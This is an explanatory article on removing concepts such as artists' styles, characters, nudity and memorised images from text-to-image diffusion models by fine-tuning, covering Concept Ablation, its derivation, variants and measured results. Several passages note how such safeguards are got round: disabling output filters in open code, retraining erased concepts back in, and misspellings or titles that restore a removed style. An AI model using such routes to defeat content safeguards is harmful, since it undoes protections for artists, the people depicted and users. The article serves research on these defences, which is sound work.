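# Removing concepts from text-to-image models by fine-tuning, and the use of continual learning to forget selectively

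## What it means to remove a concept from an image generator

Concept erasure means changing a trained text-to-image model so that it no longer draws a particular thing. A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. A concept is anything a prompt can name and the model can draw, such as an artist's style, a person, a cartoon character, or nudity. Many researchers consider concept erasure part of machine unlearning, an older field that studies how to undo the influence of particular training data on a model.

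The unwanted concepts come from the training data. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in most early experiments, learned from more than 2.32 billion English image-text pairs scraped from the web. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that the dataset's creators had marked images that might be inappropriate, and that the makers of Stable Diffusion kept them. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) recounts that users soon found they could imitate a working artist's style by naming the artist in a prompt, and that several artists sued. Requests for removal also arise from privacy law, since Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the deletion of their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024)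 notes that how far this right reaches into a trained model is still under discussion.

### How a diffusion model learns and draws

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it learns to draw by learning to clean up noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that later models follow. Training takes an image $x_0$, picks a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (1,000 in their experiments), and mixes the image with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

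$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

The constant $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_1$ is a slightly grainy copy of the image and $x_T$ is practically pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, the denoiser, receives the noisy image and the step number and has to predict the noise. The loss is the average squared error of that prediction over images, steps and draws of noise:

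$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise $x_T$ and computes, for each $t$ down to 1,

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of the per-step constants $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_t$. Each pass subtracts a scaled part of the predicted noise and adds back a little fresh noise $\sigma_t z$, except at the last step. The picture is therefore the result of many noise predictions in a row, and anyone who changes what the denoiser predicts for a given prompt changes what the model draws for it. Every fine-tuning method for removing concepts relies on this.

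The squared error can also be interpreted as a difference between probability distributions. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is the average, over samples from the first distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable each sample is under the first than under the second. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and swapping them generally changes its value. Ho and colleagues started from a bound on the likelihood of the training images that consists largely of KL divergences between Gaussian distributions, one for each denoising step. When two Gaussians have the same fixed spread, the divergence depends only on the squared distance between their centres, and for a diffusion model that distance reduces to an error in predicted noise. So, apart from the weight given to each step, training one denoiser to match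 another's noise predictions amounts to training it to draw from the same distribution of images.

Running diffusion on full-size images takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and the other restores it. The diffusion process then runs on latents, and the second network turns the finished latent into an image. Stable Diffusion works this way. In the formulas below, $x_t$ can stand for either a noisy image or a noisy latent.

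### How the prompt reaches the picture

A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to place images and their captions close together in one space of vectors. The denoiser takes the encoded prompt $c$ as a further input, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$, and the text acts on the image through the cross-attention layers, which compute

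$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from locations in the half-finished picture. The layer computes the keys $K$ and the values $V$ by multiplying the prompt by two learned matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The vectors have length $d$. For each location, the layer compares the query with every word's key, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the words' values. A location where a cat's ear is forming may draw mostly on the value for "cat".

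Because $W_K$ and $W_V$ act on text alone, they are an obvious place to intervene, and *TRACE* (2025), a later erasure method, says they determine how textual concepts shape the image. Gandikota and colleagues illustrated the difference between cross-attention and self-attention with two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the prompt contained the word, while self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, contributed to the car's features in both pictures. An edit confined to cross-attention should therefore act mainly on prompts that name the concept, while an edit elsewhere can affect the concept even when the prompt doesn't name it.

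One more mechanism decides how strongly the prompt counts. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, delete the prompt from a random share of training examples, so that the same network also learns to denoise without any text. At generation time the model makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right]$$

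When the guidance scale $s$ is 0, the prompt has no effect. At 1, the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1, it extrapolates beyond that prediction. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with $w = s - 1$.) A higher scale makes pictures fit the prompt better but vary less, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) also describes. The term in brackets acts roughly like a built-in classifier's signal for how to make the picture look more like $c$. Reversing its sign moves generation away from $c$, and several removal methods use this.

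### Target, anchor and surrounding concepts

Suppose a developer must remove Van Gogh's style, the target concept, from a model. The model will still draw something when a user types his name, so the developer has to decide what it should draw. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) let the developer name an anchor concept to replace the target. The anchor should be broader than the target or similar to it, and here it is "painting". After a successful removal, a request for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh yields an ordinary painting of olive trees. Monet's style is a surrounding concept, meaning one that is close to the target but should survive. Damage tends to show first in surrounding concepts, and Kumari and colleagues concede that their removal of Van Gogh sometimes degraded Monet.

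Removing a concept has three requirements. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) define two of them using a recognition model $F$, which returns the concept it detects in a generated picture. For any prompt that contains the target concept, $F$ must return something else. For a prompt that contains any other concept, $F$ must still return that concept, which is known as retention. The third requirement is that removal use little computation. Citing Gandikota and colleagues, Lee and colleagues report that retraining Stable Diffusion v2 would take roughly 150,000 GPU-hours, or about seventeen years on a single graphics processor. The method of Kumari and colleagues takes around five minutes per concept.

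The two conditions on $F$ are easy to meet separately but hard to meet together. A model that produces only noise never draws a Van Gogh, and an untouched model retains everything. This difficulty isn't limited to diffusion models. *Obliviate* (2026) applies concept erasure to autoregressive image generators, which build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. In these models too, a stronger push away from the target generally erased more, but in one of them, EMU3-Gen, it also markedly reduced image quality.

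### Why change the weights at all

Developers have three other ways to keep a concept out of a model's pictures, and each still does something better than editing the weights.

Developers can filter the training data and train the model again. The makers of Stable Diffusion did this for version 2.0, in a run that took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues then tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a set of real users' prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had collected because they tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a drop of roughly half, though filtering may not account for all of it. Users complained that image quality had suffered. Heng and Soh (2023) observe in *Selective Amnesia* that filtering billions of images is hard in itself, and that every new request would require another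 full training run. Yet only retraining without a particular image guarantees that it had no influence on the weights. For material that is illegal to hold or use, such as images of child sexual abuse, Bogen and colleagues think that removal from the training data may be necessary, though still not sufficient.

Filtering the outputs takes far less computation. Stable Diffusion shipped with a safety checker, a classifier that checks each finished picture and withholds those it classifies as inappropriate. The filter works regardless of how the prompt is worded and leaves the model's other abilities untouched, but anyone who runs the code can switch it off. On lexica.art, a public image-generation site, Schramowski and colleagues tried prompts that they knew would trigger the checker and got the pictures without any apparent restriction. This is mainly a problem for models whose weights are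 public, since a company that keeps its model behind a web interface controls the filter.

The third alternative, steering during generation, is the contribution of Safe Latent Diffusion. At each step the model makes one more noise prediction, for a text $c_S$ that lists unwanted concepts, and the guidance formula gains a correction $\gamma$:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - \gamma\right],\qquad \gamma = \mu\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\right]$$

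(The step number is omitted for brevity.) The factor $\mu$ is zero except at elements where the prediction for the prompt minus the prediction for the unwanted text is below a chosen threshold. The correction can also start after a few steps have fixed the composition, so that it changes details but not the layout. The model itself does not change, and an operator can edit the list of concepts as plain text or set different strengths for a professional artist and a four-year-old. Weight editing does not allow this. Work on steering continues, for example in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026).

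Like the output filter, steering can be deleted by a user who has the code. Gandikota and colleagues claimed only that their fine-tuning method matched Safe Latent Diffusion at removing offensive images. They argued for changing the weights because a developer can then publish the altered file with no separate component for a user to disable. But they overstated the protection when they wrote that nobody could circumvent the edit, even with access to the weights. Kumari and colleagues conceded in the same year that a user with the weights could train the concept back in, and later tests have recovered erased concepts without any retraining. Weight editing still makes evasion harder, because deleting a line of code is no longer enough.

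### Suppressing an output and deleting what was learned

Bogen and colleagues separate two goals that are both called "unlearning". Removal eliminates the influence of given training data on a model's weights, while suppression keeps certain content out of its outputs. Retraining without the data is the usual "gold standard" for removal, but it applies only to identifiable items in a dataset. A concept is not such an item, because nobody can list every image from which a model learned what a Van Gogh looks like. Removal also does not guarantee suppression. A model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that resembles him, because generative models combine and extend what is in their training data. By these definitions, fine-tuning a model to stop drawing a concept aims at suppression, even though it works by changing weights.

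Ordinary outputs can't show whether such an edit also destroys what the model had learned. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, note that a diffusion model tends to produce a coherent picture even from a meaningless string of letters. So if an edited model produces a coherent picture of something else when prompted with "image of a dog", it may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or the word may just no longer guide it to draw one. The paper calls the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance, and it reports signs of avoidance in several well-known methods.

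### The measures

Nearly every experiment in this field reports some of the following measures, all of which can mislead in ways that matter for comparing methods.

- The CLIP score is the similarity, in CLIP's shared space, between a generated picture and a text such as "Van Gogh"; it should fall for the target and hold steady for surrounding concepts.
- Classifier accuracy is the share of pictures in which a recognition model finds the concept that the prompt named, and some authors reverse it for the target, so that a high "unlearning accuracy" means that the classifier seldom finds the concept. CLIP accuracy, which Kumari and colleagues use, makes CLIP the classifier and has it choose between two concepts, such as target and anchor.
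- The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) takes two sets of pictures, summarises the features that an image-recognition network extracts from each set as a Gaussian, and gives the distance between the two Gaussians; lower means more alike.
- The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares features of the same kind without assuming a Gaussian shape, and it copes better with small sets, such as the 200 pictures per concept that Kumari and colleagues generate.
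- A nudity-detector count is the number of detections that a program such as NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts, makes in pictures from a fixed list of prompts, usually I2P.

What an FID or KID score measures depends on the reference images. When these are real photographs, the score indicates image quality. Kumari and colleagues instead compare the edited model's images with the original model's, so KID measures how much the edit changed the output. When they remove Van Gogh's style, they want a high KID for Van Gogh images and a low one for Monet images, because the model should keep Monet's style.

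## Concept Ablation, which trains the model to draw a replacement

Kumari and colleagues tested their method, Concept Ablation, on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The method needs neither the original training data nor any real pictures. The model draws its own training images from prompts that name the anchor, and a few minutes of fine-tuning then train it to draw the same kind of image when a prompt names the target. For example, a prompt for Grumpy Cat, a real cat famous from internet memes, then produces an ordinary cat.

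### Why raising the training loss fails

Kumari and colleagues began with a simpler idea that needs no anchor. Ordinary training lowers the denoiser's error on pictures and their prompts, so training that raises the error on pictures of the target should make the model forget it. They minimised

$$\max\left(1 - L(x^*, c^*),\ 0\right) + \lambda\,\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert_2$$

where $x^*$ is an image that the original model drew for the target prompt $c^*$, $L$ is the ordinary diffusion loss, $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the weights in training. The first term pushes the loss up until it reaches 1. Because the added noise has a variance of 1, a denoiser that always predicted zero would have an average squared error of 1 per number, so the push ends at about the point where the denoiser has become useless on these images. The second term, with $\lambda = 10$,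 penalises any movement of the weights.

A denoiser can be wrong in countless ways, and this objective does not favour any of them. With longer training, the model drew increasingly noisy pictures. Related concepts also got worse. Removing the Star Wars robot R2D2 this way changed pictures of BB8, another Star Wars robot, more than removing it with Concept Ablation did. The model uses the same weights to draw both robots, and the penalty restrains all weights equally, whether or not BB8 depends on them.

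In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) measured the damage from raising the loss without the ceiling and the penalty. They took a diffusion model of celebrity faces and raised its loss on a single face for 60 steps. The FID rose from 30.3 to 334.3, and the model no longer drew faces of any quality. They attribute the collapse to predicted noise that keeps growing in magnitude. Raising the loss worked when they combined it with ordinary training on the images to keep, and held its gradient to about a tenth of the ordinary loss's gradient. The FID ended at 25.1, and the similarity between the unwanted face and the model's reconstruction of it fell from 0.87 to 0.36 on SSCD, a network that detects copied images.

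### From matching images to matching noise predictions

Concept Ablation gives the denoiser a definite prediction to make in place of the old one. Let $c$ be an anchor prompt such as "photo of a cat" and $c^*$ the matching target prompt, "photo of a Grumpy Cat". The images that the fine-tuned model draws for $c^*$ should follow the distribution of the images that the original model draws for $c$. Kumari and colleagues express this as a KL divergence over whole denoising runs, from pure noise $x_T$ to the finished image $x_0$:

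$$\min_{\theta'}\ D_{KL}\left(p_\theta(x_0,\dots,x_T \mid c)\ \Vert\ p_{\theta'}(x_0,\dots,x_T \mid c^*)\right)$$

Nobody can compute this quantity directly, because it ranges over every possible run. Three steps turn it into something a training program can evaluate.

The probability of a run is the probability of its starting noise multiplied by the probability of each denoising step given the image before it. Both models start from the same Gaussian noise, so that factor cancels when one probability is divided by the other. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum with one term per step:

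$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_0,\dots,x_T \mid c)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta'}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c^*)}\right]$$

Next, the term for step $t$ involves only $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$. The probabilities of all the other images in the run integrate to one and drop out. What remains is a KL divergence between two single denoising steps, averaged over noisy images that the original model produces on its way to drawing a cat:

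$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p_\theta(x_t\mid c)}\left[D_{KL}\left(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\ \Vert\ p_{\theta'}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c^*)\right)\right]$$

Finally, each denoising step is a Gaussian with a fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$, which is the same for both models. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. According to the generation formula of Ho and colleagues, each centre is a combination of $x_t$ and the predicted noise. Both models start the step from the same $x_t$, which therefore cancels and leaves only the difference between the predictions:

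$$\frac{(1-\alpha_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t\,(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)}\ \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c^*,t)\rVert^2$$

The fraction depends only on the noise schedule, and a weight $w_t$ replaces it in training. So to make the model draw a cat when the prompt names Grumpy Cat, it is enough to give the denoiser a noisy picture of a cat and train its prediction for "Grumpy Cat" towards the original model's prediction for "cat".

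### The stop-gradient shortcut

In this form the objective is still expensive. Every training example would need a fresh run of the original model from pure noise down to step $t$, and the computer would have to hold two copies of a large network. Kumari and colleagues avoid both costs. They draw a stock of finished anchor images in advance and add noise to them with the ordinary formula, which yields an $x_t$ for any step at once. For the anchor's prediction they use the network in training instead of a frozen original:

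$$L_{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\lVert \text{sg}\left(\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c,t)\right) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c^*,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, an instruction to the training software to treat the enclosed value as a constant. The update therefore moves the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" towards the prediction for "cat", rather than moving the two towards each other.

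The shortcut assumes that the model's predictions for the anchor stay about the same throughout fine-tuning. The stop-gradient does not enforce this, because the same weights compute both predictions, so an update meant for "Grumpy Cat" also shifts "cat" a little. If "cat" drifts, the target drifts with it, and the loss can fall to zero while both prompts produce the same poor images of a cat. The drift should be slight in a hundred small steps, but longer or broader training allows more of it. *Unmasking the Veil* (Garg and Tiwari, 2024), an independent reproduction of Concept Ablation, may have encountered this drift. Garg and Tiwari fine-tuned every weight of the denoiser to remove the Starbucks logo, with "logo" as the anchor. The Starbucks logo disappeared, but the CLIP score for "logo" also fell, and they suspect that the model was losing logos in general.

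Kumari and colleagues protect the anchor with a regularisation term, $\lambda L(x,c)$, which is the ordinary diffusion loss on an anchor image $x$ with its anchor prompt. They consider it necessary when the target's name contains the anchor's, as "Grumpy Cat" contains "cat", and there it keeps the word "cat" tied to the cats that the original model drew. In their experiments, they used the term, with $\lambda = 1$, only for Grumpy Cat and memorised images. No term in the loss protects surrounding concepts such as Monet's style, which are preserved only because the training is short and the prompts are specific.

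### Relabelling images instead, and one step worked through

Kumari and colleagues also tried a variant that does without the anchor's prediction. They attached the prompt "photo of a Grumpy Cat" to the generated picture of an ordinary cat and continued with standard training, in which the denoiser has to predict the noise $\epsilon$ that was really added:

$$L_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c^*,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

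They call this variant noise-based and the version with the stop-gradient model-based.

The following example uses invented numbers and shrinks the latent, which in Stable Diffusion holds thousands of numbers, to two.

1. The stored picture of a cat is $x = (0.8, -0.4)$. At the chosen step $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.64$, so the image counts 0.8 and the noise 0.6.
2. The program draws the noise $\epsilon = (0.5, -1.0)$ and mixes it in, which gives $x_t = (0.94, -0.92)$.
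3. For "photo of a cat" the denoiser predicts $(0.4, -0.9)$. For "photo of a Grumpy Cat" it predicts $(0.1, -0.3)$.
4. With $w_t = 1$, the model-based loss is $0.3^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.45$, and the noise-based loss is $0.4^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.65$.
5. Suppose that a model-based update moves the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" a fifth of the way towards the prediction for "cat", to $(0.16, -0.42)$. The loss falls to 0.288.
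6. The same update may nudge the prediction for "cat" to, say, $(0.39, -0.88)$. If the program met the same noisy image again, it would train towards these slightly different numbers, because no frozen copy of the original model exists to correct them.

With the regularisation term switched on, the program would also add the anchor's own error in step 4, $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$.

Even if the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" matched the prediction for "cat" exactly, the noise-based loss would still be 0.02, because no denoiser can infer all of the noise from $x_t$. When the original model predicts the noise well for the anchor, both losses have the same minimum on average, but random noise makes the individual updates of the noise-based variant more erratic, which probably explains why it was slower. Kumari and colleagues used 200 steps for it and 100 for the model-based variant, and when they raised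 the learning rate to speed it up, the pictures showed artifacts. The noise-based variant also did worse on R2D2 and on Nemo, the animated clownfish. The two variants performed equally well only when training changed only the text embedding, the vectors that represent the words of the prompt. Garg and Tiwari found the same ranking in their own runs on Grumpy Cat and Van Gogh, but they scored only 25 images per result, which is enough for a ranking but not for exact figures.

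### Reversing the divergence, or replacing it

The objective derived above uses the forward KL divergence, which averages over pictures of the anchor. Swapping the two distributions gives a different objective, the reverse KL, which averages over pictures that the fine-tuned model draws for the target prompt. Kumari and colleagues approximate the reverse KL by adding noise to pictures of Grumpy Cat drawn by the original model, and they leave the rest of the loss unchanged. Training then corrects the denoiser on noisy pictures of Grumpy Cat instead of noisy pictures of ordinary cats.

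The reverse version was slightly worse for objects and characters, because surrounding concepts degraded more, and marginally better for styles. It removed some famous Van Gogh paintings that the forward version left intact. Kumari and colleagues also ran it with ten real pictures each of Van Gogh's work and Grumpy Cat. This worked too, although more slowly for Grumpy Cat. They kept generated images as the standard because someone has to write a suitable caption for every real picture.

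Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence*, widened the choice further. KL is one member of a large family of measures of how far two distributions differ, the f-divergences, and several others also reduce to a simple formula for Gaussians. The squared Hellinger distance leads to the loss

$$-\,w_t\exp\left(-\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c^*,t)\rVert^2\right)$$

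The gradient of the Hellinger loss is the gradient of the squared error multiplied by the same exponential. When the two predictions are far apart, the multiplier is close to zero, so an extreme example barely changes the weights. In one of the paper's experiments, training with the squared error produced degenerate images partway through 500 steps and then recovered, while training with the Hellinger loss stayed stable.

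The Hellinger loss preserves some surrounding concepts better than the squared error, but not all. When Novello and colleagues removed Salvador Dalí's style from Stable Diffusion v1.4, both losses lowered CLIP accuracy for Dalí from 0.80 to 0.10 or less. Accuracy for Snoopy stayed at 1.00 with the Hellinger loss and fell to 0.67 with the squared error, but accuracy for Van Gogh's style fell from 1.00 to about 0.5 with either loss. When they removed Grumpy Cat, the Hellinger loss again preserved Snoopy better (0.97 against 0.70), but accuracy for Grumpy Cat itself was also higher (0.70 against 0.53), so some of the better retention may reflect weaker removal. These runs lasted 2,000 steps, twenty times as long as the standard run of Kumari and colleagues, which gave side effects far more time to build up.

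### The recipe

To remove an object or a character, Kumari and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. ChatGPT writes 200 captions that contain the anchor word, for example "cat".
2. The original model draws 1,000 images from these captions, with 200 denoising steps per image.
3. A simple text replacement turns "cat" into "Grumpy Cat" and so produces the target prompts.
4. Fine-tuning changes only the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers. It runs for 100 steps on batches of 8 images, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ multiplied by the batch size.

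For a style, the captions come from a search for texts close to "painting" in CLIP's embedding space, and the target prompts add phrases such as "in the style of Van Gogh". On two A6000 GPUs, 100 training steps take about three minutes, not counting the 200,000 denoising steps needed to generate the 1,000 images beforehand.

Concept Ablation still works when many details of its training change. With 200 images instead of 1,000, it removed Grumpy Cat just as well and harmed surrounding concepts only slightly more, while using 10,000 images did not improve the results. Using fewer distinct prompts slowed training. Captions from an open-source language model gave nearly the same scores as captions from ChatGPT. Two other anchors for Grumpy Cat, "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae", also worked. The choice of which weights to train matters more. Changing only the text embedding was as effective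 on correctly spelled names, but the misspelling "Van Gough" could bring the style back.

The procedure does not restrict which concept someone removes or what replaces it. Kumari and colleagues warn that the same few minutes of training could delete a concept that users want, or make a model draw Garfield whenever someone asks for Grumpy Cat.

### Results on characters and styles

The main experiments removed four characters and four styles. They replaced Grumpy Cat with "cat", Snoopy with "dog", Nemo with "fish" and R2D2 with "robot", and the styles of Van Gogh, Dalí, Monet and the illustrator Greg Rutkowski with "painting". Kumari and colleagues generated images from ten prompts for each concept and did the same for related concepts, such as four other cat breeds for Grumpy Cat. In all eight cases the model drew the anchor instead of the target, and the paintings kept their subject but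 lost the artist's style. Safe Latent Diffusion also suppressed the characters, as did negative prompts, which steer generation away from a named concept, but both changed related concepts more.

Ablation also affected some neighbouring concepts, such as Monet's style. Garg and Tiwari suggest that close concepts have similar distributions in the model, so shifting one also shifts the others.

To test unrelated subjects, Kumari and colleagues generated 30,000 pictures from captions in MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and computed the FID against the real photographs. The edited models averaged 16.99, compared with 16.35 for the original. This small difference rules out general damage to everyday scenes, but not damage to a particular artist or character, since such subjects rarely appear in the captions. Garg and Tiwari report that in their reproduction, some concepts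 far from the target degraded.

Concept Ablation still removes a style well by recent standards. Novello and colleagues compared how well nine existing methods removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion v2.1. Concept Ablation had the lowest CLIP accuracy for the target, 0.2, and scored 0.78 for the concepts to be kept. The method with the best retention, 0.92, still had a CLIP accuracy of 1.0 for Van Gogh, so it had hardly removed his style. The Hellinger loss also scored 0.2 and 0.78 in this test, which casts some doubt on its advantage over the squared error for short style removals.

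Concept Ablation can remove several concepts from one model at once. Kumari and colleagues merged the training sets of all four characters and trained for four times as many steps, then did the same for the four styles. CLIP accuracy fell about as far for each target as in single removals, and it held steady for surrounding concepts. However, *Forget Many, Forget Right* (2026) tested simultaneous removal on Imagenette, a benchmark of ten everyday object classes, and found that the methods it compared with its own became less reliable as the number of classes grew. Merging the training sets also requires knowing every removal request before training begins.

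### Memorised images

Some captions make Stable Diffusion reproduce a picture from its training data almost exactly. The target is then a single image with no obvious broader category to use as an anchor, so Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the caption and generated images from each version. Many paraphrases also produced the copy. The researchers added the three that did so most often to the original caption as target prompts, and used the ten that did so least often as anchor prompts. They then discarded any remaining copies from the 1,000 images generated with the anchor prompts, so that the model trained only on other pictures with similar content.

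The paper tested this on eight images and counted a picture as a copy when its SSCD similarity to the original was at least 0.5. Fine-tuning all the denoiser's weights worked best, usually for 800 steps.

| Memorised image | Copies before (%) | Copies after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer for the game *The Long Dark* | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| *Captain Marvel* film poster | 95.0 | 0.5 |
| News picture for the game *Bloodborne* | 83.5 | 0.5 |
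| Phone case with a New Orleans house | 65.5 | 0.0 |
| Van Gogh's café terrace | 56.5 | 1.5 |
| Black-and-white portrait of a tiger | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Photograph of Anne Graham Lotz | 26.5 | 0.0 |
| Canvas print with the letter M | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 60.1 | 0.3 |

These rates apply to the captions that the training targeted. After Garg and Tiwari removed a memorised image of a bitcoin, a vague sentence about volatile cryptocurrency investments still produced it. *Finding DoRI* (2025) addresses this problem by searching for text embeddings that reproduce the memorised image, then fine-tuning the model against them. It reports that five passes over the training examples were enough to remove the images reliably.

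Alberti and colleagues hold that a single training image has no anchor, so their method does not use one. It combines ordinary training with a limited increase in the loss. For each of 45 captions that trigger copying in Stable Diffusion v1.4, they generated 128 images, automatically sorted them into copies and others, and trained the model to forget the copies and keep the rest. In almost 90% of cases, none of 16 new images was a copy and a measure of image quality stayed above a set threshold. But when a caption produced only copies, they had to edit it by hand until it sometimes produced a different image. In practice, both this method and Concept Ablation rely on finding prompts that produce similar but not identical images.

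More recent work finds that copying depends on a small part of the network. *Unconsciously Forget* (2025) reduced memorisation by deleting a small share of the model's components, with a slight loss of quality on COCO captions. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) suppresses a handful of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. On a copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4 fine-tuned to memorise 2,500 captioned pictures, it struck a better balance between reducing copies and following the prompt than the methods it was compared with. Kumari and colleagues found that changing all the weights worked best, which is compatible with these results because training every weight does not show which ones mattered.

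### Prompts that do not use the name

Concept Ablation trains on prompts that contain the target's name, so it may not affect prompts that leave the name out. After Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his *Starry Night*. They could remove the title as a further target because they had noticed it, but a developer cannot list every phrase that produces an artist's work. They also acknowledge that someone might find such a phrase by automatic search.

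It is unclear how often this happens. Garg and Tiwari prompted their edited models with the titles of two other Van Gogh paintings, and the pictures did not show his style. They also prompted with a description of R2D2 as a white and blue droid whose head resembles a radar dish, and did not get the robot. They judged only a few sample pictures by eye, so the result shows little more than that titles and descriptions do not always bring back a removed concept. *Starry Night* may be a special case, because it is so famous that the model could have learned to link the picture directly to its title.

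*Unlearning Concepts in Diffusion Model via Concept Domain Correction* (2024) introduces DoCo, a method meant to extend the removal to related prompts. It trains a classifier to tell the model's outputs for the target from its outputs for the anchor, and trains the model until the classifier can no longer do so. This is intended to align the two sets of outputs as a whole, including for prompts outside the training set, and the paper reports that the removal extends even to strongly related prompts. However, when Novello and colleagues compared methods on Stable Diffusion v2.1, DoCo barely removed Van Gogh, leaving a CLIP accuracy of 0.9, against 0.2 for Concept Ablation. They were promoting a rival method and used a different version of the model, but given their result, DoCo's removal has not yet been shown to generalise.

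## Choosing the replacement style or subject

An anchor that is broader than the target or similar to it can still be one of many things, and the choice affects more than what users see after a removal. The weights that draw the target also draw other concepts, and the anchor determines how far training has to move them. Many methods nevertheless use the same replacement for every target, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested whether that is wise. (The "targets" of their title are the replacements, that is, the anchors.)

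The options range from a near relative of the target to no picture at all:

| Kind of replacement | Example | Tried by |
|---|---|---|
| Broader category | Grumpy Cat → "cat" | Kumari and colleagues |
| Generic style | Van Gogh → "painting" | Kumari and colleagues |
| Different specific style | Van Gogh → "pop art style" | Heng and Soh |
| Close relative | English springer → Clumber spaniel | Bui and colleagues |
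| Opposite | Nudity → "a person wearing clothes" | Heng and Soh |
| Unrelated subject | Brad Pitt → "male clown" | Heng and Soh |
| Empty prompt | English springer → no text | Bui and colleagues |
| Pure noise | Airplane → random pixels | Heng and Soh |

### What users see afterwards

Heng and Soh used noise as the replacement only for small image generators, which they trained to forget the handwritten digit 0 or the class "airplane". For celebrities in Stable Diffusion, they wanted pictures that still suited the rest of the prompt, so they replaced Brad Pitt with "a middle aged man" and Angelina Jolie with "a middle aged woman". Of 1,000 pictures their model made from prompts that named Pitt, 5.8% contained no detectable face, compared with 34.7% for the method of Gandikota and colleagues. Heng and Soh criticise that method for giving the user no control over what appears instead, but it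 removed the likeness more thoroughly. A celebrity detector gave the faces it found in that method's pictures an average probability of 0.02 of being Pitt, compared with 0.08 for Heng and Soh's model and 0.61 for the original.

Heng and Soh also replaced both actors with clowns, and said in a footnote that they did not mean to call the actors clowns. A replacement can insult the person who asked for the removal. It can also appear when the prompt doesn't name that person. When Heng and Soh prompted the edited models for a realistic portrayal from the film *Maleficent*, the images showed Jolie's replacement.

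The anchor can also be the harmless part of a combination. Kumari and colleagues removed "kids with guns" by using "kids" as the anchor. They also trained the model on separate pictures of kids and of guns so that it kept both concepts. For the combined prompt, the CLIP score for "guns" fell from 0.60 to 0.52, while the score for "kids" fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

### Which other concepts suffer

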